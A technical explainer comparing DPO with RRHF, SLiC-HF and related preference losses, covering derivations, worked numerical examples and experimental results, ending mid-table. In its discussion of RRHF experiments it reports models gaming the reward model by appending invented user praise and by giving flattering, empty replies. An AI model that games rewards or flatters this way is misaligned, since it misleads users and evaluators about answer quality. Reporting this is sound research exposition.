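# Ranking, offset and odds-ratio alternatives to Direct Preference Optimization: how RRHF, ORPO and related losses compare with DPO

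## Preference pairs, likelihood training and the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labelled as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a more direct way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, engineers first train a separate reward model to predict which responses people like, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. DPO does not use a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model's parameters to minimize a single loss function.

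Several other losses use the same kind of data. RRHF and SLiC-HF, both from 2023, apply a ranking penalty when a worse response scores above a better one, or too close below it. ODPO modifies DPO by requiring the better response to win by a set amount. SimPO drops the reference model, the frozen copy against which DPO measures change. ORPO compares the odds of the two responses while also training the model to reproduce the better one. In a common notation, these losses differ in only a few places, and some of them become the DPO loss under precise conditions.

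### How a language model scores a response

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, up to and including a special token that closes the response. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

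log π_θ(y | x) = log π_θ(y_1 | x) + log π_θ(y_2 | x, y_1) + log π_θ(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) + …

Here π_θ is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, with parameters θ. Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so a long response tends to have a lower total than a short one, whatever its quality. Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised log-likelihood, a per-token average that largely removes this effect.

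Summing token log-probabilities can rank two responses differently from averaging them. Suppose the chosen (better) response to a prompt has 40 tokens and a total log-probability of −48, or −1.2 per token, while the rejected (worse) response has 20 tokens and a total of −30, or −1.5 per token. The rejected response's total is higher by 18, which makes it about 66 million times as probable as the chosen one, but the chosen response's average is higher by 0.3.

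Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with good responses to maximise log π_θ(y | x), or equivalently to minimise the negative log-likelihood. For the 40-token response above, that loss is 48, or 1.2 per token. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, criticise this objective because likelihood does not separate serious errors from trivial ones. In a summary, an invented fact matters much more than a clumsy synonym, yet SFT trains the model to assign probability to every response in the dataset, including the poor ones. SFT data also contain no responses labelled as bad. When Rafailov and colleagues continued fine-tuning a summarisation model on only the chosen summaries, it did not improve significantly.

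### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for winning, l for losing). Typically both responses come from the SFT model, and a human annotator or another model picks the better one. These comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

To learn from comparisons one needs some account of how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. Each response has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and the chance that an annotator picks y_1 over y_2 depends on the two rewards, r_1 and r_2 for short, as follows:

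p(y_1 beats y_2 | x) = exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)) = σ(r_1 − r_2)

The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a reward difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula on a different scale.

The model depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. The derivation of DPO relies on this property. The model also assumes that each response has a single reward, so it cannot represent someone who consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, lists such cycles and disagreement between annotators among the ways human data violate this assumption, which DPO inherits from RLHF.

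A reward model in RLHF is a network r fitted to preference pairs by maximum likelihood, which means minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset. The DPO loss has the same form, with a different quantity in place of r.

### Reward maximisation with a KL penalty

Given a reward, the second stage of RLHF looks for a policy that scores well on it without moving far from where it started. For each prompt the objective is to maximise

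(average of r(x, y) over responses y from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A smaller β lets the policy move further from π_ref to increase reward.

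The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and a policy that strays from such text can find poor responses with a high predicted reward. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the best policy would put all of its probability on the highest-reward response. RLHF systems typically optimise this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that has to sample new responses throughout training and is sensitive to its settings.

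### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact, known from earlier work on reinforcement learning, that this objective has an exact solution. Write the KL term out and the quantity to maximise becomes the average, over responses from π, of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of

log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y) / β

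Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the normaliser, is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, and makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of π_r, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The first is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the optimal policy. With β = 0.1, every extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by e, about 2.7.

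Nobody can use this formula directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could produce. Solving it for the reward gets around the difficulty:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward of a response is thus β times its log-ratio, the log-probability under the optimal policy minus that under the reference, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. In the difference r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel, and the difference is all that the Bradley–Terry model needs. What remains is to put the trainable policy π_θ in the place of the unknown π_r and fit it by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model. For one pair the loss is

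L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

Training averages this over the dataset. The quantity β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) acts as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality. If the reference gives every response a positive probability, any reward function can be converted to exactly one reward of this log-ratio form by adding a function of the prompt alone, which changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

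The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is

−β × σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) × (∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x))

with r̂_w and r̂_l for the implicit rewards of the two responses. A descent step moves in the opposite direction, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. (The loss constrains only the difference, so both can fall together.) The factor σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) is a weight between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, when policy and reference are identical, approaches 1 for a pair that the implicit reward orders badly wrong, and fades towards 0 as the pair comes right.

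Rafailov and colleagues consider this weight essential. For comparison, they trained a model simply to raise log π_θ(y_w | x) and lower log π_θ(y_l | x), and on summarisation prompts it produced line after line of the word "when". The comparison removes the reference model as well as the weight, so it cannot show which of the two prevents the collapse. It does show what happens when nothing stops the rejected response's log-probability from falling without limit. In the same experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, against 57% for PPO's.

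### The reference model as an offset

The four log-probabilities inside the loss can be grouped by model instead of by response. Write δ_θ = log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x) for the gap under the policy and δ_ref for the same gap under the reference. Then

L_DPO = −log σ(β(δ_θ − δ_ref))

The sample code that Rafailov and colleagues published computes the loss in this order. Because the reference model is frozen, δ_ref is a constant for each pair, and it is the reference model's only contribution to training on that pair. It acts as an offset that the policy's gap must exceed for the implicit reward to rank the pair correctly.

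Suppose that in the example above the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −29, and that β is 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40 | 20 | |
| Log-probability, policy | −48 | −30 | δ_θ = −18 |
| Average per token, policy | −1.2 | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| Log-probability, reference | −50 | −29 | δ_ref = −21 |
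| Change from the reference | +2 | −1 | +3 |

The policy's gap exceeds the offset by 3. Multiplying this by β gives a logit (the argument of σ) of 0.3, so the loss is −log σ(0.3), about 0.554. Since the start of training, the loss has fallen from log 2, about 0.693, and the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.43. The logit equals the averaged gap of +0.3 only by coincidence. With β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the logit would be 1.5 and the loss about 0.20.

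So the implicit reward ranks this pair correctly while the policy still gives the rejected response a far higher total probability. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. When δ_ref is negative, the gradient weight shrinks as the policy improves on the reference, even if δ_θ is still below zero. In the example, the weight would fall to about 0.11 by the time δ_θ reached zero. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, about 45% of the pairs had a negative δ_ref even when the reference was a model already trained with SimPO. To fix this, Yuan and colleagues replace δ_ref with zero wherever it is negative and leave the rest of DPO unchanged.

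How much a negative offset matters depends on how a "wrong" ranking is defined. Yuan and colleagues use summed log-probabilities, which penalise longer responses. The reference model in the example averages −1.25 per token on the chosen response and −1.45 on the rejected one, so it favours the chosen response per token, and its negative gap comes entirely from that response's extra 20 tokens. Presumably some of the 45% are pairs of this kind.

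Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same observation. They argue that the derivation of DPO is valid only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. This seems doubtful, because the closed-form solution makes the optimal policy's gap equal to δ_ref plus the reward difference divided by β. Subtracting δ_ref and multiplying by β recovers the reward difference whether the gap is positive or negative, and the Bradley–Terry step needs nothing else. When their condition fails, the policy that is optimal under the KL-regularised objective itself ranks the rejected response first. In the example, this happens unless the reward difference exceeds 2.1, which requires that more than about 89% of annotators would pick the chosen response. If that is unacceptable, the problem lies in the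 objective or the choice of reference, and DPO inherits it.

### Score, link function, offset and likelihood term

The form −log σ(β(δ_θ − δ_ref)) suggests a template that fits the other losses too:

loss = ℓ(β × (gap − offset)) − c × log π_θ(y_w | x)

The score is the number the loss assigns to each response, such as its log-probability, its average log-probability per token or its log-odds. The gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and the offset is the amount by which the gap has to exceed zero. Papers often call the offset a margin, and many use the same word for the gap. Some subtract the offset after multiplying the gap by β, and dividing that offset by β converts it to the form above.

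The link function ℓ turns the result into a loss. DPO uses the logistic link, ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), which equals −log σ(z). The hinge link, max(0, −z), is zero once the gap reaches the offset, and the squared link penalises a gap above or below its target. The last part is the likelihood term, which is the SFT loss on the chosen response multiplied by a weight c. Losses without this term have c = 0.

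In these terms, DPO's score is the summed log-probability, its link is logistic, its offset is δ_ref, and it has no likelihood term. Using the log-ratio to the reference as the score and setting the offset to zero gives the same loss, but the first description makes it easier to see what changes when a method discards the reference.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, breaks the family down in a similar way. It lists the reference term, the target margin and the way a method combines preference learning with fine-tuning among the things that vary, and warns that these differences are substantive. Removing the reference changes the implicit regularisation. A link that stops at a finite margin also behaves differently from the logistic loss on data that the model can separate perfectly, because the logistic loss keeps rewarding a wider gap without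 limit, though more and more weakly.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) reduces preference losses to a canonical form made of added score terms, a weight and a link function. It counts two methods as equivalent if they imply the same preference orderings and the same optimal decisions. Of 33 methods, ten fall into DPO's class, including DPO itself. RRHF, SLiC-HF, SimPO and ORPO fall outside it, though SimPO and ORPO share a class. Methods in the same class can still have different gradients, and the gradient determines how a model changes over a few thousand steps of training.

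### Why people looked for alternatives

One practical complaint about DPO is that training needs a reference model as large as the model being trained, which adds to memory use and computation (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024, *SimPO*). This overhead is real if both models are in memory together, but it is partly avoidable with a fixed dataset because δ_ref never changes. Yang and colleagues compute δ_ref once for every pair before training begins, and then no longer need the reference model.

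DPO is also the second of two training stages. It starts from a model that has been through SFT. If no suitable model exists, one has to be trained first. Rafailov and colleagues had no such model for their dialogue experiments, so they fine-tuned a base model on the chosen responses. ORPO merges the two stages into one.

Meng and colleagues also object that DPO optimises a different quantity from the one that guides generation. A model generates text without a reference model, guided roughly by the average log-probability under the policy alone. They found that after DPO training, the chosen response had a higher average than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. Dropping the reference removes this mismatch and changes the training signal considerably. If the offset in the example were 0 instead of −21 and everything else were unchanged, the loss would be about 1.95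 and the gradient weight would be 0.86, twice its value under DPO. Yuan and colleagues object that the reference also stabilises training, and they cite work in which DPO with a stronger reference matches or beats reference-free methods.

Finally, a preference label records which response won but not by how much. Amini and colleagues note that an annotator will reject a toxic response far more firmly than one that is only slightly less helpful than the alternative. Some annotation projects record the strength of a preference, on a scale from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", and in other tasks a classifier scores each response. The DPO loss doesn't use this information. Two pairs with the same four log-probabilities get the same loss, 0.554 in the example, even if one rejected response is dangerous and the other is only a little dull.

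## Hinge ranking losses: RRHF and SLiC-HF

RRHF also uses only the order of the responses, even when a reward model has scored them. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) considered comparisons easier to learn from than the rewards themselves. They proposed the method in *RRHF*, a few weeks before DPO appeared, as a simpler substitute for PPO. A standard PPO setup holds four models in memory: the policy, a reward model, a frozen reference, and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect from a partly written response. RRHF training needs only the policy if the responses have been collected and scored beforehand.

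### The RRHF algorithm

For each prompt x, the method works as follows.

1. Collect k responses, y_1 to y_k. They can come from the model itself, from other models or from people, and poor responses are useful as well as good ones.
2. Give each response a reward r_i, using a reward model or human judges.
3. Compute each response's length-normalised log-likelihood under the policy, p_i = log π_θ(y_i | x) / |y_i|, where |y_i| is its number of tokens.
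4. For every pair in which response j has the higher reward, add max(0, p_i − p_j) to the ranking term. This is zero if the policy already scores the better response at least as high.
5. Add the SFT loss on the response with the highest reward.

The loss for one prompt is therefore

L_RRHF = Σ max(0, p_i − p_j) − log π_θ(y_best | x)

where the sum covers all pairs with r_i < r_j. In the template of score, link, offset and likelihood term, RRHF has the average log-probability as its score, a hinge as its link, an offset of zero and a likelihood weight of 1. It has no reference model.

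In the main experiments k was six, which gives up to fifteen pairs per prompt. Four responses came from the starting model and two from a dataset of human preferences. According to *Wombat*, the guide to the released code (GanjinZero, 2023), the reward model also scores the dataset's chosen and rejected responses. Its ordering replaces the human label wherever the two disagree. This reward model agreed with the label on only 68% of held-out pairs.

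In the running example, k is 2. The chosen response has the higher average, so the ranking term is max(0, −1.5 + 1.2) = 0, leaving only the likelihood term of 48. The reference model also ranks the two responses correctly. If RRHF training had started from that model, this pair would have contributed only supervised fine-tuning from the first step, unless updates on other prompts had reversed the order.

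### BRIO and its offsets

RRHF's ranking term comes from BRIO, a method that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) developed for training summarisation models. They found that the probabilities a standard summariser gives its own summaries are a poor guide to their quality. For each news article, they compared the best and worst of the candidate summaries written by BART, a pre-trained model. They measured quality with ROUGE, which scores overlap with a human-written summary. BART gave the better candidate the higher probability only 54.8% of the time. After training with a ranking loss, it did so 79.6% of the time.

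BRIO sorts the candidates from best to worst and, for each candidate i that stands above a candidate j, adds

max(0, f_j − f_i + (j − i) × s)

Here f is the response's log-probability divided by |y|^α. The exponent α controls how strongly the score corrects for length, and α = 1 gives the average log-probability per token. The constant s sets the offset. With the 16 candidates Liu and colleagues used, the best must outscore the second by s and the last by 15s.

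Yuan and colleagues left the offsets out because they got good results without them and because tuning s takes time. The second reason is easy to believe, since Liu and colleagues searched for s between 0.00001 and 1 and settled on 0.001 for two news datasets and 0.1 for a third. The exponent α, which changes the scale of the scores, also differed (2.0 for the first two and 0.6 for the third). Converted to summed log-probability for two summaries of average length, using word counts in place of token counts, the three values of s are roughly 3, 15 and 0.7. So even in common units, there was no natural value to carry over to dialogue.

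Some independent evidence also suggests that offsets need not depend on rank. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) introduced SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) and compared several ranking losses on four summarisation datasets. A hinge with one fixed offset improved the average ROUGE score by 4.27% over the fine-tuned model, compared with 3.49% for BRIO's rank-dependent offsets and 3.63% for offsets proportional to the difference in quality. These gaps are small, and the comparison did not include an offset of zero, which RRHF uses. *BRIDO* (2025), a method for reducing hallucination in summaries, still uses BRIO's loss and sets the offset by difference in rank or score.

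With averages as scores, the actual gap in the running example is 0.3, so an offset would have made a difference only if it was larger than that. A required gap of 0.1 gives a ranking term of zero, while a required gap of 0.5 gives 0.2.

### An average next to a sum

In Yuan and colleagues' formulas for RRHF, the ranking term compares averages over tokens, while the likelihood term is a sum over tokens. They add the two terms without weights, so the likelihood term is usually much larger.

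To see by how much, suppose the annotator in the running example had preferred the 20-token response. The policy's averages are then in the wrong order, and the ranking term is −1.2 + 1.5 = 0.3. The likelihood term, now on the 20-token response, is 30, a hundred times as large. But the gradients of the two terms matter more than their values. The likelihood term raises log π_θ of the better response with a coefficient of 1. The ranking term raises it with a coefficient of 1/20, because it divides by length, and lowers log π_θ of the worse response with a coefficient of 1/40. With six responses the gap narrows somewhat, because the best one can be in five misordered pairs, which raises its ranking coefficient to 5/20. For a best response of 100 tokens, the maximum would be 5/100.

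If the likelihood term were also an average, its coefficient on the 20-token response would be 1/20 too, and the two terms would raise that response's likelihood equally strongly. It is easy to overlook whether an implementation does this. RRHF's training code adds about 30 lines to the SFT script of Stanford's Alpaca project, and such scripts normally average the cross-entropy over tokens. Up to an overall factor, averaging is equivalent to keeping the sum and multiplying the ranking term by the length of the best response. Anyone reproducing RRHF from the formulas alone could therefore make the ranking term tens of times too weak or too strong compared with the original.

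Whether the likelihood term is summed or averaged also affects how to read one of the preliminary experiments. BRIO multiplies its ranking term by 100, and Liu and colleagues found this much better than a weight of 1 on one of the news datasets. Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 10 and 100 and got worse results. At a weight of 10, a summed likelihood term would still be larger than the ranking term on most long responses, while with an averaged one the ranking term would dominate wherever the policy had pairs in the wrong order. A difference in scale may explain part of the disagreement with BRIO, because on that dataset an exponent of 2 makes BRIO's scores far smaller than averages. It can't explain all of it, since BRIO also used a weight of 100 where the exponent was 0.6.

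### The SLiC-HF loss

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied the SLiC method to human preferences. Their loss for one pair is

L_SLiC-HF = max(0, m − log π_θ(y_w | x) + log π_θ(y_l | x)) − c × log π_θ(y_target | x)

which is max(0, m − δ_θ) plus a weighted likelihood term. The offset m is the same for every pair, and they set it to 1. Unlike RRHF's, the score is the summed log-probability. The authors describe the likelihood term as a way to keep the policy near the SFT model, as the KL penalty does in RLHF, but without a second copy of the weights.

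The target response in that term can be the human-written response from the SFT data or the best of several responses sampled from the SFT model, so it does not have to be the chosen response of the pair.

SLiC-HF obtains its pairs in one of two ways. The direct version takes them from a dataset of human comparisons, often between responses that other models wrote. In the sample-and-rank version, the SFT model writes several responses to each prompt, and a ranking model trained on human comparisons ranks them two at a time in a knockout tournament. Eight responses yield seven pairs, one from each match.

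In the running example, the policy's gap δ_θ is −18, so SLiC-HF's ranking term is 1 + 18 = 19, while RRHF's is 0. If the annotator had preferred the 20-token response, the gap would be +18, and SLiC-HF's ranking term would be 0, while RRHF's would be 0.3. In both cases, one term is zero and the other is positive. This difference comes entirely from RRHF's division by length, not from the hinge or the offset.

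### The gradient of a hinge

For a pair short of the offset, the gradient of SLiC-HF's ranking term is

−(∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x))

The hinge loss's gradient has a weight of 1 until the gap reaches the offset, and 0 after that. DPO's gradient points in the same direction, but its weight fades gradually as the gap grows. In a common comparison, repeated in PyTorch's documentation, DPO is logistic regression on preference data and SLiC is almost a support vector machine, a classifier whose solution depends only on the examples at or inside its margin.

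The table follows the running example's pair as the policy's gap grows, with the DPO settings from before (δ_ref = −21, β = 0.1).

| Policy's gap δ_θ | RRHF ranking term | SLiC-HF ranking term | SLiC-HF weight | DPO loss | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −21 (reference) | 0 | 22 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| −18 (policy) | 0 | 19 | 1 | 0.554 | 0.43 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.04 |

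SLiC-HF's constant weight pushes the two log-probabilities apart as hard at −2 as at −21. By the time the hinge switches off, at +1, DPO's weight has dropped to 0.10. For a pair that both losses consider badly wrong, the two links behave much alike, because the logistic weight is then close to 1 as well. They differ near the threshold and past it. (Swapping the hinge for the logistic link and the fixed offset for δ_ref turns SLiC-HF's ranking term into the DPO loss, apart from the factor β.)

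RRHF's ranking term has the same on-off gradient, except that each log-probability is divided by |y|. Over a list of responses, the contributions from each pair add up. The gradient pushes a response up once for every worse response that currently scores above it and down once for every better response that scores below it, so the pushes on a response in the middle of the list may cancel out.

With an offset of zero, the ranking term stops affecting a pair of responses once their average log-probabilities are equal. It would be zero for a policy that gave all six responses the same average log-probability, no matter how much their rewards differed. The likelihood term separates the best response from the rest, because it keeps raising that response's probability after the ranking term reaches zero. Nothing in the loss explicitly requires a gap between the second-best response and the worst.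 Gaps do appear in practice, because updates overshoot and because training on one response changes the probabilities of similar ones, but the loss doesn't control their size.

### RRHF's experiments

Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which people chose between two replies from an AI assistant. They started from the 7-billion-parameter models LLaMA, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that had. A publicly available reward model ranked the responses for training and also scored the results. Higher scores are better, and most are negative.

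| Model | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human-preferred replies in the dataset | −1.24 |
| Alpaca before training | −1.18 |
| Alpaca with PPO | −1.03 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, diverse beam search | −1.03 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, top-p sampling | −0.96 |
| Alpaca without training, best of four samples | −0.97 |

The two RRHF rows differ in how Alpaca generated the four training responses. One used diverse beam search, which looks for several highly probable responses that differ from one another, and the other used top-p sampling, which draws each token at random from the most probable ones. Three runs with diverse beam search scored −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05, and RRHF with top-p sampling beat PPO by more than the spread between those runs. However, the PPO settings came from a software library's example for a different model with 6 billion parameters, and more tuning might have improved PPO's results.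 Starting from plain LLaMA, RRHF scored −1.34 and PPO −1.62, but RRHF's text was less fluent as measured by a separate language model.

Human judges saw no real difference between RRHF (diverse beam search) and PPO. In 100 comparisons, RRHF won 27, lost 25 and tied 48. A lead of two in 100 is well within chance, though Yuan and colleagues read it as RRHF outperforming PPO. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict only 58% of the time. RRHF's lead was much clearer against the dataset's preferred replies, with 59 wins, 11 losses and 30 ties.

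Yuan and colleagues tested the ranking term by removing it and training Alpaca on the best response alone, with samples from ordinary beam search. The average reward was −1.14, against −1.03 with the ranking term. Alpaca began at −1.18, so most of the gain disappears without the ranking. This result is easier to explain if the two terms had similar strength in training than if the likelihood term was many times stronger, as the printed formulas imply. The ranking also affected the model's probabilities. When Yuan and colleagues used the trained policy's average log-probability to pick the better of the two replies in each pair from the dataset, RRHF's model was correct 62% of the time. Alpaca managed 45% and Alpaca with PPO 46%, both worse than guessing, even though PPO had raised the reward as much as RRHF.

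The RRHF paper describes its method as a "best-of-n learner". Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a model, scores them and keeps the best, which improves quality but multiplies the computation needed for every answer. As evidence, the paper reports that the trained model's average reward is close to the average reward of the best training response for each prompt.

| Starting model and training responses | Average of all responses | Average of the best | Trained model |
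|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, diverse beam search plus dataset | −2.18 | −1.27 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca, diverse beam search plus dataset | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Alpaca, dataset pairs only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca, second round of sampling | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Alpaca, third round of sampling | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

The match is close in the first three rows and gets worse when the trained model writes new responses for another round. Yuan and colleagues attribute the later gaps to how they handled text that exploited the reward model. The trained model had begun to append an invented exchange in which the user praises its answer, which raised its reward. They cut this text before scoring the trained model but not before scoring the training responses. They report that without the cut, the rewards are again close to the best in the training data. Some of the agreement in those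 later rounds therefore comes from exploiting the reward model.

The third row is the most relevant to DPO because it uses only one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. RRHF lowered Alpaca's score on this measure from −1.18 to −1.31. The likelihood term trains the model to imitate the better of two replies, and in this dataset even the better replies score lower on average than Alpaca's own. LLaMA and a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on the dataset's chosen replies also ended at −1.31. RRHF needs at least one response worth copying for each prompt, and Yuan and colleagues likewise conclude that its performance follows the quality of the samples.

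In another RRHF experiment, the policy generated fresh responses during training, as in PPO. The average reward rose to 0.34, but the model produced friendly, empty replies that repeatedly thanked the user. Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward mostly fixed this and gave an average reward of −0.86, the best legitimate score in the study. But a KL penalty requires a reference model, which RRHF was designed to avoid. Training on a fixed set of responses seems to have limited how far the policy could exploit the reward model, and so to have partly replaced the reference model.

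### SLiC-HF's experiments

Zhao and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using 64,000 human comparisons from earlier work by Stiennon and colleagues. Stiennon's team had used PPO to train a 6-billion-parameter model on the same task. The main SLiC-HF model had only 770 million parameters, though the ranking model that sorted its training samples had 11 billion.

In the main comparison, human raters preferred SLiC-HF's summaries to the PPO model's by 66% to 34%. The SFT models that the two methods started from did not differ significantly in quality. When a reward model replaced the ranking model, raters preferred SLiC-HF by 56% to 44%, which was not a significant difference. SLiC-HF's summaries averaged 37 words, against 33 for PPO's, and when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the two methods performed about equally well. The safest reading is that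 SLiC-HF matched PPO with a far smaller policy and a simpler training procedure.

A second set of experiments separates the ranking term from plain imitation of good responses. The ranking model judged how often each system's summary beat the human-written one:

| Training | Wins against human summaries | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 45% | 24 |
| Further SFT on the chosen summaries | 52% | 31 |
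| Further SFT on the best of 8 samples | 65% | 28 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 83% | 41 |
| SLiC-HF, sample and rank | 86% | 38 |

The judge in this table is the model that selected the training pairs for the last row, so the figures probably overstate that version's performance. However, human raters confirmed the order. They compared four summaries of each of 100 posts and chose SLiC-HF's as the best 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and those of the SFT model and the further fine-tuned model 5% each. Using the best sample instead of the human-written summary as the target for the likelihood term barely changed the win rate, from 86.2% to 85.5%.

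In the direct version, the summaries kept getting longer as training went on, even as the loss fell normally. Zhao and colleagues chose a checkpoint from before the growth went too far. They suspect the cause is the training data, which contain summaries unlike anything their own model would write. The summed score may also contribute. A longer response starts with a lower total, so a pair in which the longer response won is more likely to fall short of the offset, as the running example does by 19. Pairs in which the shorter response won often satisfy the hinge from the start and contribute no ranking gradient. Even if annotators had no preference for length, the pairs that still contribute a gradient would mostly favour the longer response.

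## When a hinge ranking loss becomes the DPO loss

SLiC-HF's hinge loss has a sharp corner, while DPO's logistic loss is smooth. As β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches a hinge whose offset is the reference gap δ_ref.

### The large-β limit

Write z = δ_θ − δ_ref for the amount by which the policy's gap exceeds the reference's. The DPO loss for one pair is then log(1 + exp(−βz)). The sum 1 + exp(−βz) is at least as large as the bigger of its two terms and at most twice as large. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

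max(0, −z) ≤ L_DPO / β ≤ max(0, −z) + (log 2) / β

The two bounds meet as β grows, so

L_DPO / β → max(0, δ_ref − δ_θ)

Yang and colleagues prove the same limit by treating positive, negative and zero z separately. The bounds also show that the error is largest at z = 0, where it equals 0.693/β. The table shows the convergence for the running example (z = 3), a pair at the reference gap, and a pair 3 below it.

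| β | L_DPO / β at z = 3 | at z = 0 | at z = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.54 | 6.93 | 8.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 3.40 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 3.00 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 3 |

At β = 0.1, the hinge approximates the DPO loss poorly for this pair. DPO begins to resemble a hinge only when z is several times 1/β, which here means a change of several tens in the summed log-probabilities.

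The slopes also converge, except at z = 0. As β grows, the gradient weight σ(−βz) tends to 1 for negative z and to 0 for positive z, but at z = 0 it stays at 0.5. DPO training normally starts at z = 0 on every pair, because the policy initially equals the reference. The limiting hinge has its corner there, so whether training with it can start depends on the slope the software assigns to the corner.

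### What β scales

Dividing a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum, but DPO training uses the undivided loss. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the gap z is −β × σ(−βz), so β determines both how sharply the loss bends and how large each update is. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, varied β by a factor of 20 and found that the gradient at the first training step was proportional to β to within about 2%.

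This complicates the usual view of β as the strength of the KL penalty, which implies that a smaller β should let the policy move farther from the reference. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 raised the final KL divergence from 0.54 to 0.83 per token, as expected, but at much smaller values the policy barely moved.

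A simple model accounts for the reversal. Suppose training effectively stops once the gradient β × σ(−βz) drops below some tolerance τ. Solving for z gives

z = log(β/τ − 1) / β

For β below 2τ, the gradient is too small from the start. The distance travelled peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW rescale each update, which hides much of this effect until β is very small.

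Because the loss depends on β and z only through their product, its value is also a poor guide to how far a policy has moved. In one of Kruzhilov's comparisons, a run with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate had nearly identical validation losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three.

As β approaches zero, the loss, after dividing by β and subtracting the constant (log 2)/β, approaches the straight line −z/2. Every pair then has a weight of one half however wide its gap, and δ_ref no longer affects the gradient. This is essentially the objective that raises one log-probability and lowers the other. Rafailov and colleagues trained with that objective and got output that repeated the word "when" for pages. Kruzhilov also found training less stable at β = 0 than at any positive value.

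### From RRHF's ranking term to DPO

The limit makes it possible to list what separates RRHF from DPO.

| | RRHF | DPO | Effect of switching to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | Any number, compared in pairs | Two | Fewer comparisons |
| Score | Average log-probability | Summed log-probability | Changes the optimum |
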